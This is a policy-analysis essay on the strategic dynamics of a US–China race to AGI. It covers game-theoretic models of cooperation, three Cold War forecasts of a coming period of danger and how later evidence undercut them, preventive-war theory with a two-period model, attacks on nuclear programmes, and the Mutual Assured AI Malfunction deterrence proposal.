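### Why a deadline leaves less room for trust

Countries that meet again can punish each other for racing, which may make caution worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues therefore repeat their game over many rounds, and the game ends when a round produces AGI, which any round may do. Suppose two countries promise to be cautious, and that if either breaks the promise, both will race from the next round until AGI arrives. Suppose also that the winner takes all, the shared cost is 20, and any profits before AGI can be ignored.

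Keeping the promise is worth 50 to each country. Breaking it is worth 70 if AGI arrives in the same round, before the rival can react, and 30 if it arrives later, when both are racing. If each round has a 10 per cent chance of producing AGI, breaking the promise is worth 34 on average, so both countries keep it. If the chance is 60 per cent, breaking it is worth 54 and the agreement collapses. The prize and the danger are the same in both cases, but when AGI is near there are too few rounds left for the threat of punishment to matter.

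A round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival is racing and to respond. Suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving within a year. The promise fails with yearly inspections but holds with quarterly ones, because the chance of AGI arriving in each round drops to about 20 per cent. Faster inspection can therefore make up for some of the lost time.

The problem is even worse if both sides know exactly when the game will end. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither side has a reason to be cautious in the last round, because no punishment can follow. Since both will race in the last round anyway, the threat of punishment is empty in the round before, and so on back to the first. This does not happen in a trust game, where each side prefers to be cautious even in the last round if it expects the other to be. Believing in a short window therefore does the most harm when governments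 also believe that the winner takes all. The harm occurs whether or not the window is real, because governments act on their beliefs.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find something similar for two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger begins when the leading company's AI gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, a company would slow down for a while even against a rival that never did, so constant racing by both is no longer stable. At risk levels in between, either racing or pacing can last, and the threat of a future race can keep both companies pacing. But if companies can hide new systems for a time before releasing them, pacing at these middle levels may last only if that time is short, because a longer one lets a company that cheats build a bigger lead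 before its rival responds. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), poor monitoring leads to a war of attrition between companies that would each stop only if the other did.

Openness helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model but usually increases the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and cannot punish a rival for neglecting safety. A government deciding what to disclose has to consider both effects, since the same inspection could reveal that a rival is keeping its promise and that the rival is only a month behind.

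*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, finds that repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make competition between the United States and China worse. Cooperation may become possible once Root adds to the model shared risks that build up over time.

### What assumed payoffs cannot show

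The people who build these models choose the payoffs, and small changes to them can reverse the conclusion. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, shows this with two players who can each start a process in which AI builds better AI. A player who starts one gains 1, but each process causes expected damage of r to both players. If r is 0.25, both gain from going ahead together. At 0.75 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 1.5 neither should start, whatever the other does. These results assume that two processes are twice as dangerous as one. If the second adds no danger, the game at 1.5 becomes a trust game, in which each player should start only if the other does.

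Conitzer compares that last case to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights a candle anyway, the other might as well do the same. Conitzer finds it hard to see why they would get into this situation, except through a habit formed when the candles were tiny.

The moral stakes are just as hard to measure. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, compares building superintelligence with a complete pause. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country that trusts its rival to pause should pause too once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 per cent. If a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent. How bad losing would be doesn't affect the threshold, because nobody loses during a pause. A commenter objected that leaders who expect superintelligence to save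 them from dying of old age might value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. A safe move took a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5, but each unsafe move raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe move. They chose it more often when their opponent had just made one, and there was weaker evidence that they chose it less when ahead, though both of these results come from exploratory analyses. Because each player bore their own risk, we can infer little from the experiment about a catastrophe that both sides would share. The results do suggest that real players may pay more attention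 to each other than to the size of the danger.

Most of the models also assume both sides see the same game. Suppose Washington thinks the winner will take all, while Beijing expects a 60–40 split. Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, if it realises this, will race too. Each then expects 35 instead of 47.5. One government's belief in a decisive advantage is enough to make both race, even if the belief is false.

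## Three Cold War predictions of a period of danger

Governments have acted before on the fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Three times during the Cold War, American officials and experts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon be able to cripple the United States, named the years of greatest danger, and called for a rapid military build-up. Declassified American documents show how they arrived at those years, and Soviet records show what the Soviet Union was building at the time of the third prediction.

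### NSC-68 and 1954

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American intelligence expected it. A group of officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department then wrote *NSC-68*, a secret National Security Council review of American strategy, and finished it in April 1950. They expected the greatest danger in 1954.

The date came from a CIA estimate that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by the middle of 1950 and 200 by the middle of 1954. Nitze's group assumed that about half of the 200 would reach their targets. A hundred atomic explosions would seriously damage the United States, so the group called the day the Soviets reached 200 bombs a "critical date". If the Kremlin then thought that a surprise attack could cancel America's atomic superiority, it might be tempted to strike. In that case, two large arsenals would make war more likely instead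 of preventing it.

The group assumed that the attack would be a surprise and that American defences would be no better than those already planned. They admitted that the CIA had incomplete information. They also reaffirmed an official judgement from 1948 that Soviet leaders probably did not intend to attack the United States.

NSC-68 rejected a first strike on the Soviet Union and recommended a rapid build-up of American and allied forces. America could afford the build-up, since it was spending 6 to 7 per cent of its national product on defence, while the Soviet Union was spending nearly 14 per cent of an economy about a quarter the size. The build-up was meant to push the critical date "into the future" and give the Soviet system time to change.

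President Truman had not yet approved the plan when the Korean War broke out in June 1950. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* recounts the enormous build-up that followed. No attack on the United States came in 1954 or afterwards, although the Soviet arsenal kept growing. By 1957, another American panel estimated that the Soviet Union had enough material for at least 1,500 weapons, far more than the critical 200. Nitze's group was more accurate in its undated warning of limited attacks in places that America was too weak to defend. North Korea invaded the South within three months.

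The Air Force was among those that gained. Its civilian head, Stuart Symington, was already pressing for a faster build-up. In late 1949 he warned against a "business-as-usual course of inaction", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He may well have believed this, but he was also asking for money for his own service.

### The Gaither report and the missile gap

In 1957, after several years of rearmament, another group of experts concluded that the greatest danger still lay ahead. The government had asked them to study how to protect civilians from nuclear attack and how well American forces deterred one. The panel, usually called the Gaither committee after its first head, H. Rowan Gaither, reported on 7 November, five weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*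 (1976) reprints the panel's report with a critical foreword.

The panel thought the threat might become critical "in 1959 or early 1960", when the Soviet Union would have intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). It set out a timetable of what would happen if America kept to its existing programmes.

| Period | What the panel expected |
|---|---|
| 1957 to 1959 or early 1960 | American bombers can devastate the Soviet Union, but a surprise attack in a quiet period could destroy them on the ground |
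| Then to 1961 or 1962 | Soviet ICBMs can destroy the bombers at their bases, and America has neither comparable missiles nor radar to detect the attack |
| Then to between 1970 and 1975 | Both sides have many missiles, but radar, hardened missile bases and bombers on alert help America to strike back |
| After that | Attack and defence compete without end, in an "extremely unstable equilibrium" |

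So the panel did not expect lasting safety after the critical period. It also saw a window of opportunity in the first period, when America might negotiate from a position that "might never be as strong again".

The panel relied heavily on economic trends. The Soviet economy was a little over a third the size of the American one and was growing one and a half times as fast. If Soviet military spending kept rising at its recent rate and American spending stayed flat, the Soviets might be spending twice as much as the Americans within a decade. The most alarming missile forecasts came from the Air Force and the CIA in the summer of 1958. They expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, perhaps as early as 1959 if the Soviets made a crash effort, and thousands later in the 1960s.

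The panel thought the risk would be "unacceptable" without immediate action. It wanted enough bombers on alert for perhaps 500 to escape a surprise attack, 600 American ICBMs instead of the planned 80, and fallout shelters across the country. Strengthening the deterrent would cost $19 billion over five years and protecting civilians another $25 billion. The whole defence budget was then $38 billion a year.

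Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then a young analyst at RAND working on how to prevent such an attack. *Are you really in a race?*, a forum post about mistaken arms races, quotes at length from his memoir. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks during his first summer at RAND. He and another analyst in his twenties did not join RAND's generous pension plan, because neither expected to live long enough to collect it.

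In 1961, Ellsberg learned of a new intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen ICBMs. American intelligence had observed only four, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Even a few dozen Soviet missiles would have been far too few to disarm the United States.

Ellsberg cared most about what the figure implied for Soviet intentions. The years from 1959 to 1962 had been the Soviet Union's only chance to gain the ability to disarm America with missiles, and it had not tried. He thought this "virtually demolished" the belief that the Soviets were pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. This conclusion goes a little too far, since a government can have large ambitions and still decide to wait for better missiles. But the predicted danger required a crash programme, which the Soviets had not undertaken.

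The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was partly to blame for the mistake. He had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and American analysts wrongly believed him.

Eisenhower adopted little of the panel's programme. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. His administration later had to admit that the gap had never existed, but it also obtained more money for missiles. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the alarm brought ICBMs forward by about five years. That estimate seems too high, because America was already developing two types of ICBM and planning to deploy 80 before the panel reported. The alarm probably had more effect on how many missiles America built than on when it built the first.

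The panel's advice about bombers has held up better. Bombers parked close together and unable to take off in time were vulnerable whether the Soviet Union had four missiles or four hundred, because Soviet bombers could also attack them. Keeping some of the American bombers on alert reduced this danger without requiring 600 new missiles.

### The window of vulnerability

In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union began to put several warheads on each missile and aim them at separate targets. Soviet land-based missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, and in 1976 Nitze argued that this would leave the Soviet Union with more destructive power after a nuclear exchange. He helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, whose supporters believed that Moscow wanted to be able to disarm America by striking first. An outside panel known as Team B reassessed the government's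 intelligence that year and came to a similar view. By early 1978, official estimates stated that the Soviet goal was to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) traces how these fears became a prediction with specific dates. The window was expected to open in the early 1980s, when Soviet missiles would be accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos, and close in the mid to late 1980s, when new American missiles would be ready. Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger expected five to seven dangerous years, according to *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1981).

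The prediction depended on a calculation of what each side would have left after a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union would aim two warheads at each of about 1,050 American silos, in case one missed. Its largest missiles carried ten warheads, so it would need only 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs.

The next step was to work out how many silos would survive. Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half of its warheads land. The chance that a warhead lands within a distance R is:

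1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²)

Suppose that a warhead destroys any silo within 300 metres (an invented round figure). American intelligence thought that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s had a CEP of 220 to 280 metres. At 220 metres, one warhead has a 72 per cent chance of destroying a silo and two have a 92 per cent chance. If two warheads were aimed at each of 1,000 silos, about 80 silos would survive.

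Analysts then compared the forces that remained. In 1983, the Soviet Union had more than 5,000 warheads on ICBMs and the United States had about 2,150. If the Soviets used 2,100 of theirs to destroy 90 per cent of the American ones, their advantage would grow from just over 2:1 to more than 13:1.

In the last step, the president had to decide whether to retaliate. American submarines and bombers could still devastate Soviet cities, but submarine missiles were not accurate enough to destroy the ICBMs still in Soviet silos. If the president attacked Soviet cities, the Soviets could use those ICBMs to destroy American cities. Nitze, who called one of his articles "Deterring Our Deterrent", and others on his side feared that the president would therefore do nothing. They also feared that Soviet leaders, knowing this, could get their way in a crisis without firing.

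People who accepted this argument criticised the 1979 SALT II arms treaty for preserving the Soviet advantage in large missiles. They wanted a new land-based missile, the MX, that could survive an attack and then destroy Soviet silos.

### Objections to the calculation

Much of the alarm came from counting only ICBMs. In 1983, American submarines carried about 5,000 warheads and Soviet ones about 2,000. Including these warheads, each side had about 7,000 missile warheads before the attack and would have had about 5,000 after it. Even if the Soviets had also caught half of the American submarines in port and destroyed them, the United States would have had about 2,700 missile warheads left, as well as its bombers.

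The Soviets would also have found it very hard to hit both the bombers and the ICBMs before they could be launched. Missiles from submarines near the American coast would arrive sooner than ICBMs from the Soviet Union. If the Soviets launched both at once, warheads would hit American airfields more than 15 minutes before the silos were hit, leaving time to launch the American ICBMs. If they delayed the submarine missiles so that everything arrived together, most of the bombers on alert would already have taken off.

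Nobody had ever fired hundreds of missiles at once, either. The Soviet test flights that Podvig describes covered about 6,300 kilometres, but a missile would have to fly 8,000 to 9,000 to reach an American silo. In the example above, if one warhead in ten failed, the number of surviving silos would rise from about 80 to 120. The first explosion at a silo might also destroy the second warhead on its way in, and GAO's *Triad Hearing Follow-up* (1993) reported that more silos would survive if analysts allowed for this. James Fearon has similar doubts about a first strike planned by AGI, which would also have to work on the first attempt.

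In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that an attack on the silos alone would kill between 2 and 20 million Americans through fallout. Soviet leaders would have had to risk their country's destruction on the assumption that a president would not retaliate after so many deaths.

President Reagan asked a commission chaired by Brent Scowcroft what to do about the ICBMs. In its April 1983 report, the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) accepted that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all the American silos. But it argued that planners should judge missiles, submarines and bombers together, because an attack on one would give warning to another. It still worried that a lasting Soviet advantage could encourage threats in a crisis.

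The commission recommended a small, single-warhead missile for the long term and putting the MX into existing silos in the meantime. Reagan endorsed a plan for 100 MX missiles that month, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. Those silos' vulnerability had been the reason for wanting a new missile, but the commission now defended the MX mainly as a way to match the Soviet ability to destroy hardened targets and to encourage Moscow to negotiate.

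### What later evidence showed

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, reviewed the American nuclear programme a decade later. Chelimsky (1993) presented the results to the Senate in *The U.S. Nuclear Triad*, drawing on eight classified reports from September 1992. GAO's *Triad Summary* concludes that the government had greatly overstated the vulnerability of the silos because it had overstated the accuracy, yield and reliability of Soviet missiles. The GAO had been less sceptical in August 1981, when it treated the growing Soviet threat as a reason to improve American forces (GAO, 1981).

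Podvig reached a similar conclusion from Soviet records, mainly the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry. The table applies the earlier formula to Podvig's accuracy figures, again assuming that every warhead works and destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres.

| CEP | Where the figure comes from | Chance that two warheads destroy a silo | Silos left out of 1,000 |
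|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | American estimate for the improved missiles, high accuracy | 92% | 80 |
| 280 m | American estimate for the improved missiles, low accuracy | 80% | 200 |
| 400 m | Soviet flight tests of an improved missile | 54% | 460 |
| 700 m | Soviet records for two of the three earlier missile types | 22% | 780 |

The first two results are close to an official estimate from 1981, which gave the Soviets a 75 to 80 per cent chance of destroying each silo then and about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached 75 to 80 per cent in 1991. Team B had persuaded American intelligence to lower its CEP figure for the earlier missiles from 470 metres to 400. The true figure was 650 to 700 metres, so even the original estimate, which Team B considered complacent, had overstated the missiles' accuracy.

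Losing half the silos would still have been a disaster for the United States. But with several hundred ICBMs left, as well as submarines and bombers, a president would have had many more choices than the prediction implied.

The records also cast doubt on the claim about Soviet intentions. The Soviet Union spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles and early-warning radar, which would all help it strike back after an attack. It worked on guided warheads that would have been much more accurate, but did not put them on the missiles it deployed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. A force built to survive an attack can also strike first, so these choices do not prove that Soviet leaders would never have ordered a first strike. Podvig thinks the momentum of the Soviet arms industry was the main cause of the build-up, and finds nothing in the records to suggest that a first strike was the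 aim.

According to an essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review, Reagan probably gained votes in 1980 by warning of the danger. The warnings also helped people who wanted new weapons. GAO's *The U.S. Nuclear Triad* (1993) reports that the secret Pentagon studies used to justify these weapons had little hard data on whether the threat required them. Hafemeister's *Reflections on the GAO report on the nuclear triad* (1997) notes that officials overstated how vulnerable American forces were, overestimated the proposed weapons and underestimated the existing ones, errors that all made new weapons look more necessary.

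### What the predictions had in common

In 1983, before most of this evidence was available, the political scientist Robert H. Johnson compared the three episodes in *Periods of Peril*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that each time, American experts had treated Soviet capabilities as evidence of Soviet intentions, combined several worst cases, and attached a date to the result.

The Gaither panel said it had found no evidence "to refute the conclusion that USSR intentions are expansionist", which put the burden of proof on anyone who thought otherwise. In 1950, Nitze's group had an official judgement that Soviet leaders probably did not plan to attack, but still treated the 200th bomb as critical. They had some excuse, because weapons take years to build and intentions can change faster, but a rival that is able to attack in a particular year will do so only if it wants to.

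Combining worst cases makes a danger look more likely than it is. For the window of vulnerability to matter, Soviet missiles had to be accurate and reliable, the timing had to work, the president had to hold back, and Soviet leaders had to be confident of all this. If these five conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 3 per cent. A government might reasonably insure itself against a 3 per cent chance of nuclear defeat. But the Joint Committee on Defense Production warned in its foreword to the Gaither report that the "premiums on the insurance" could outweigh its benefits, especially when new weapons prompted the other side to build more.

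The three dates came from comparing growing Soviet forces with unchanged American plans. That is a sensible way to see whether the plans need to change, but a poor way to predict the future, because governments respond to each other. The 1976 foreword complained of "annual notice" that the Soviets had just overtaken America. Because the predictions had dates, people could check them afterwards, which they can't do with Zuckerberg's undated "critical period".

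### Whether rearmament closed the windows

Defenders of the build-ups can reasonably argue that the dangers were real and passed because America acted. Nitze's group wanted to postpone the critical date, so a peaceful 1954 is what we would expect if the build-up worked. A threat can also do harm without a war. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) points out that Kissinger dismissed nuclear superiority as meaningless in 1974, but by 1979 thought that American superiority had been valuable and worried about losing it.

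If a predicted year of danger passed quietly, rearmament may have worked or the danger may have been exaggerated, so we need other evidence to tell which. If rearmament closed a window of danger, the rival should have had the dangerous capability, or been on the way to getting it, before rearmament took effect. Its records should also show that its leaders considered an attack or a threat and gave up the idea because of what America had done. If the danger was exaggerated, the rival should have lacked the capability, or its leaders should have had no plan to use it.

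The missile gap fails the first of these tests. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviet Union decided against a large ICBM force in 1958, before Kennedy's build-up. The build-up therefore cannot have been what prevented a Soviet advantage. Khrushchev did try to benefit from appearing strong. He demanded that America negotiate a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of 1961, then withdrew the demand that October. But better intelligence was enough to expose the bluff.

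The reply is also weak for the window of vulnerability. The Scowcroft Commission explained in 1983 why the silos' weakness did not leave America open to a disarming attack. The first MX missiles entered service only in 1986, in silos that were no safer than before, and Soviet accuracy kept improving until the end of the decade. Other parts of the build-up may have discouraged Soviet threats, and defenders could strengthen their case by finding a crisis in which Soviet leaders backed down because of those parts.

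NSC-68 is the hardest case to settle. The Soviet arsenal grew, America rearmed on a vast scale, and the invasion of South Korea gave people good reason to fear further attacks. To settle it, we would need to know whether Soviet leaders had considered attacking America or Western Europe in the mid-1950s, and whether American rearmament changed their minds.

There is some evidence of what Soviet leaders were thinking in the early 1980s. Air & Space Forces Magazine observed in 1981 that no Soviet authority supported the idea of a window in which Moscow had the advantage. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, cites the historian Mark Kramer's finding that Soviet leaders already believed in 1980 that their country was falling sharply behind. Americans, meanwhile, feared that the Soviet Union was about to pull ahead. The Soviet leaders' pessimism makes confident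 blackmail less likely, but there could still have been danger, because a government that expects to grow weaker may decide to fight while it still can.

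## Preventive war, and whether an AGI lead would invite attack

War kills people and destroys wealth, so two governments in a dispute can usually find some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Theorists of preventive war try to explain why a government that expects to grow weaker might fight anyway. Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), treated decline as one motive among several, and one that matters more when the decline looks steep and certain, when a later war seems likely, and when the chance of winning is much better now than it will be later. Stephen Van Evera added in *Causes of War* (1999) that a closing window also harms diplomacy, because the declining side negotiates in haste and distrusts any agreement that a stronger rival could later break. He thought mistaken beliefs about the balance of power had caused more wars than the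 balance itself.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence. His *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains preventive war as a commitment problem. Two sides can fail to reach a deal they would both prefer to war because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it once it grows stronger. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) made the size and speed of the shift in power central to this explanation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell for the point that bargaining can collapse even when both sides have complete information, so better intelligence alone would not always prevent such a war.

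### A two-period model

Suppose two countries divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining country would win a war with probability p1 in the first period and p2 in the second. The winner gets the whole prize in the period when the war starts and any later period, but the war lowers the declining country's payoff by c in each of those periods. Fighting in the first period is therefore worth p1 − c per period to the declining country.

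If the declining country stays at peace, the most its rival can give it in the first period is everything, or 1. In the second period the rival is stronger and needs to offer only what the declining country could get by fighting at that point, which is p2 − c. If δ is the weight the country gives to the second period, it fights now when:

(1 + δ)(p1 − c) > 1 + δ(p2 − c)

This simplifies to:

δ(p1 − p2) > 1 − p1 + c

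The left side is what the country loses by letting its power decline, and the right side is what it gives up today by fighting instead of accepting the most generous offer possible.

If p1 is 0.8, p2 is 0.2 and δ is 0.9, the left side is 0.54. When c is 0.1, the right side is 0.3 and the country fights. When c is 0.5, the right side is 0.7 and it refrains. (If c is larger than p2, the inequality exaggerates the case for war, because a country facing a hopeless fight can give up the prize and get 0. Allowing for this, the country in the example fights only if c is below about 0.27.)

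At the lower cost, a permanent split of 75 to 25 in the declining country's favour would leave both sides better off than war. But the rival could demand 90 in the second period, whatever it promised in the first. The declining country's decision also depends on the size of the shift. If it expected p2 to be 0.7, the left side would be only 0.09, and it would accept its decline.

### The American atomic monopoly

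The United States was in roughly this position after 1945. It was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949, and for several years afterwards it could have done far more damage to the Soviet Union than it would have suffered. People from many fields wanted to use this advantage before it disappeared. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking at once. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in 1948 that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union withdrew from Berlin and eastern Germany.

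Some officials raised the idea of preventive war in public. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that America should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and President Truman disowned the speech. Days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

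Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989) found in declassified records that the idea of preventive war had also reached the top of the US government. The title refers to America's nuclear advantage, which officials expected the country to lose. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the arms race became unbearable, the government might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. The following spring, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed considering whether to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious menace. Eisenhower turned this down, and by the end of 1954 official policy rejected both preventive war and any act meant to provoke war.

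In Trachtenberg's account, the shifting balance affected policy less dramatically. American officials avoided a showdown in 1950 and 1951, when they thought their forces were too weak, and became more willing to take risks in Korea once rearmament had strengthened those forces.

There was always a large practical objection to a preventive war, though it changed over time. In mid-1948 America had only about 50 bombs, and its planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe. By the time America had enough bombs to devastate the Soviet Union, the Soviets had some of their own. In the model's terms, c was never low. Eisenhower also asked what the winner would do with a ruined, ungoverned territory stretching from central Europe to the Pacific.

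Moral and political objections mattered too. Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Luisa Rodriguez in a November 2025 interview that American leaders didn't want to look like aggressors and didn't think the public would tolerate a nuclear first strike on the Soviets. It's hard to say how much these objections would have counted if a strike had seemed likely to bring little harm to the United States, though Eisenhower's letter suggests they were not absolute.

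### China's programme in 1963 and 1964

A decade later the Americans considered a much smaller attack, on China's nuclear programme. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the discussions in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy feared what a nuclear-armed China would do, and in July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. Officials also studied air strikes, sabotage, and raids by commandos from Taiwan.

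One of the main opponents was Robert H. Johnson, a State Department planner who would compare the three Cold War scares in *Periods of Peril* twenty years later. He argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance very little, that a raid would probably only delay it, and that nobody could be sure of having found all the facilities. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the next month.

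The bomb contained enriched uranium. American analysts had expected plutonium and thought the Chinese enrichment plant was not yet ready. A raid on the suspected plutonium programme could therefore have missed the actual source of the first bomb.

In *Nuclear Beliefs* (2017), Rachel Whitlark attributes the difference between Kennedy and Johnson to what each had believed about nuclear weapons before taking office. Kennedy had long thought their spread was very dangerous, while Johnson was less alarmed. China's technical progress was much the same whoever was president, so the difference illustrates that p2 in the model is someone's opinion. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention both Russell's proposals and the American thinking about China, and they expect governments to consider similar action against AI projects.

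### How often states use such windows

Richard Ned Lebow's 1984 article *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* concluded that states seldom do, and that the American fear of a Soviet attack during the "window of vulnerability" therefore rested on a poor theory of how governments behave. Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) seems to conclude the opposite. It argues that major wars typically begin when a dominant military power expects a deep and unavoidable decline and decides to fight while it is still ahead.

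Lebow and Copeland can both be right, because Lebow starts from the windows and Copeland from the wars. To use invented figures, if history contained 100 windows and seven major wars, five of which began with a declining power, then 95 per cent of windows passed without a major war, even though decline lay behind most of the major wars. Someone estimating the danger from an AGI lead should begin with the share of windows that passed without a major war, then ask whether this case looks more like those windows or the ones that led to war.

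Both sides discuss Germany in July 1914. German generals worried about a Russian rearmament programme due for completion in 1917 and about new Russian railways that would bring troops to the border faster. In the spring of 1914, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign minister that Germany should fight while it could still expect to do reasonably well. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought the future belonged to Russia, and later admitted that the war had in a certain sense been preventive.

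Copeland makes this fear the main cause of the war. Other historians put more weight on German ambitions, or on mistakes and risks that all the powers shared. Fear of decline alone can't explain the timing, because Germany passed up a much better opportunity in 1905, when Russia was losing a war with Japan and facing a revolution at home. In 1914 Germany also faced a crisis in the Balkans, and it had an ally demanding support and a war plan that depended on moving before Russia finished mobilising. The plan added a pre-emptive fear to the preventive one that had made German leaders willing to gamble, and it left them little time to reconsider.

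Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer analogy than great wars for what a government might do about AGI. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so when the two had fought before, when the country building the weapons was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies diverged sharply. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so the study offers little evidence about attacks on a nuclear power like China or the United States.

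The most disputed raid is Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Israel destroyed the reactor before it began operating, partly because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Defenders point out that Saddam Hussein had no nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid increased the long-term danger. Before it, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb, with no firm decision to build one and no well-organised programme. The reactor was badly suited to making weapons material, and French technicians and international inspectors would have watched it. After the raid, Saddam started a secret and much larger programme to enrich uranium, which had brought Iraq close to a weapon by the 1991 Gulf War.

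The disagreement is about what Iraq would have done without the raid. Saddam already wanted the option of a bomb, so he might have started a secret programme anyway, perhaps with a working reactor to help. But Braut-Hegghammer has the better evidence on what changed after 1981, when money, staff and political attention all increased. Syria, by contrast, never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. A raid seems to work best against a government too weak or too distracted to try again, which doesn't describe either of the leading powers in AI.

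### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A leader's window of opportunity is its rival's window of vulnerability, so each side could be the declining one at a different time in an AGI race. While America is ahead and approaching AGI, China has a reason to stop it. If America gets AGI first and China then begins to catch up, America has a reason to stop China.

Hendrycks and colleagues concentrate on the first danger. They think no major power would let a rival use AI to gain a permanent advantage, and they want to turn this threat into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A country seeking sole control of superintelligence would have to expect sabotage, beginning with covert operations to disrupt the training of its models and ending, if necessary, with physical attacks on its data centres. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) identifies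 "intelligence recursion" as the activity most worth deterring. This is when a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI with no human involvement. The paper also calls for governments to agree on a series of escalating responses, keep discussing where the limits lie, and inspect each other's facilities.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. But Hendrycks and Khoja say their scheme relies on pre-emption and needs no retaliation. Most of the sabotage they describe would, strictly speaking, be preventive rather than pre-emptive. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls the scheme an inversion of the Cold War arrangement, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first.

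Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives a determined government little reason not to race. Suppose a government thinks its rival's sabotage would fail 30 per cent of the time. If it holds back, it certainly won't get superintelligence, whereas racing gives it a 30 per cent chance at the risk of some wrecked equipment.

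Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even against such a government. Fear of it would push developers away from the riskiest methods, protecting against it would use up money and time, and a country that pressed on would reveal its intentions. These are real benefits, but they come from slowing a race that is already under way rather than from keeping the peace by deterring countries from racing. The scheme would therefore have to survive repeated attacks between nuclear powers.

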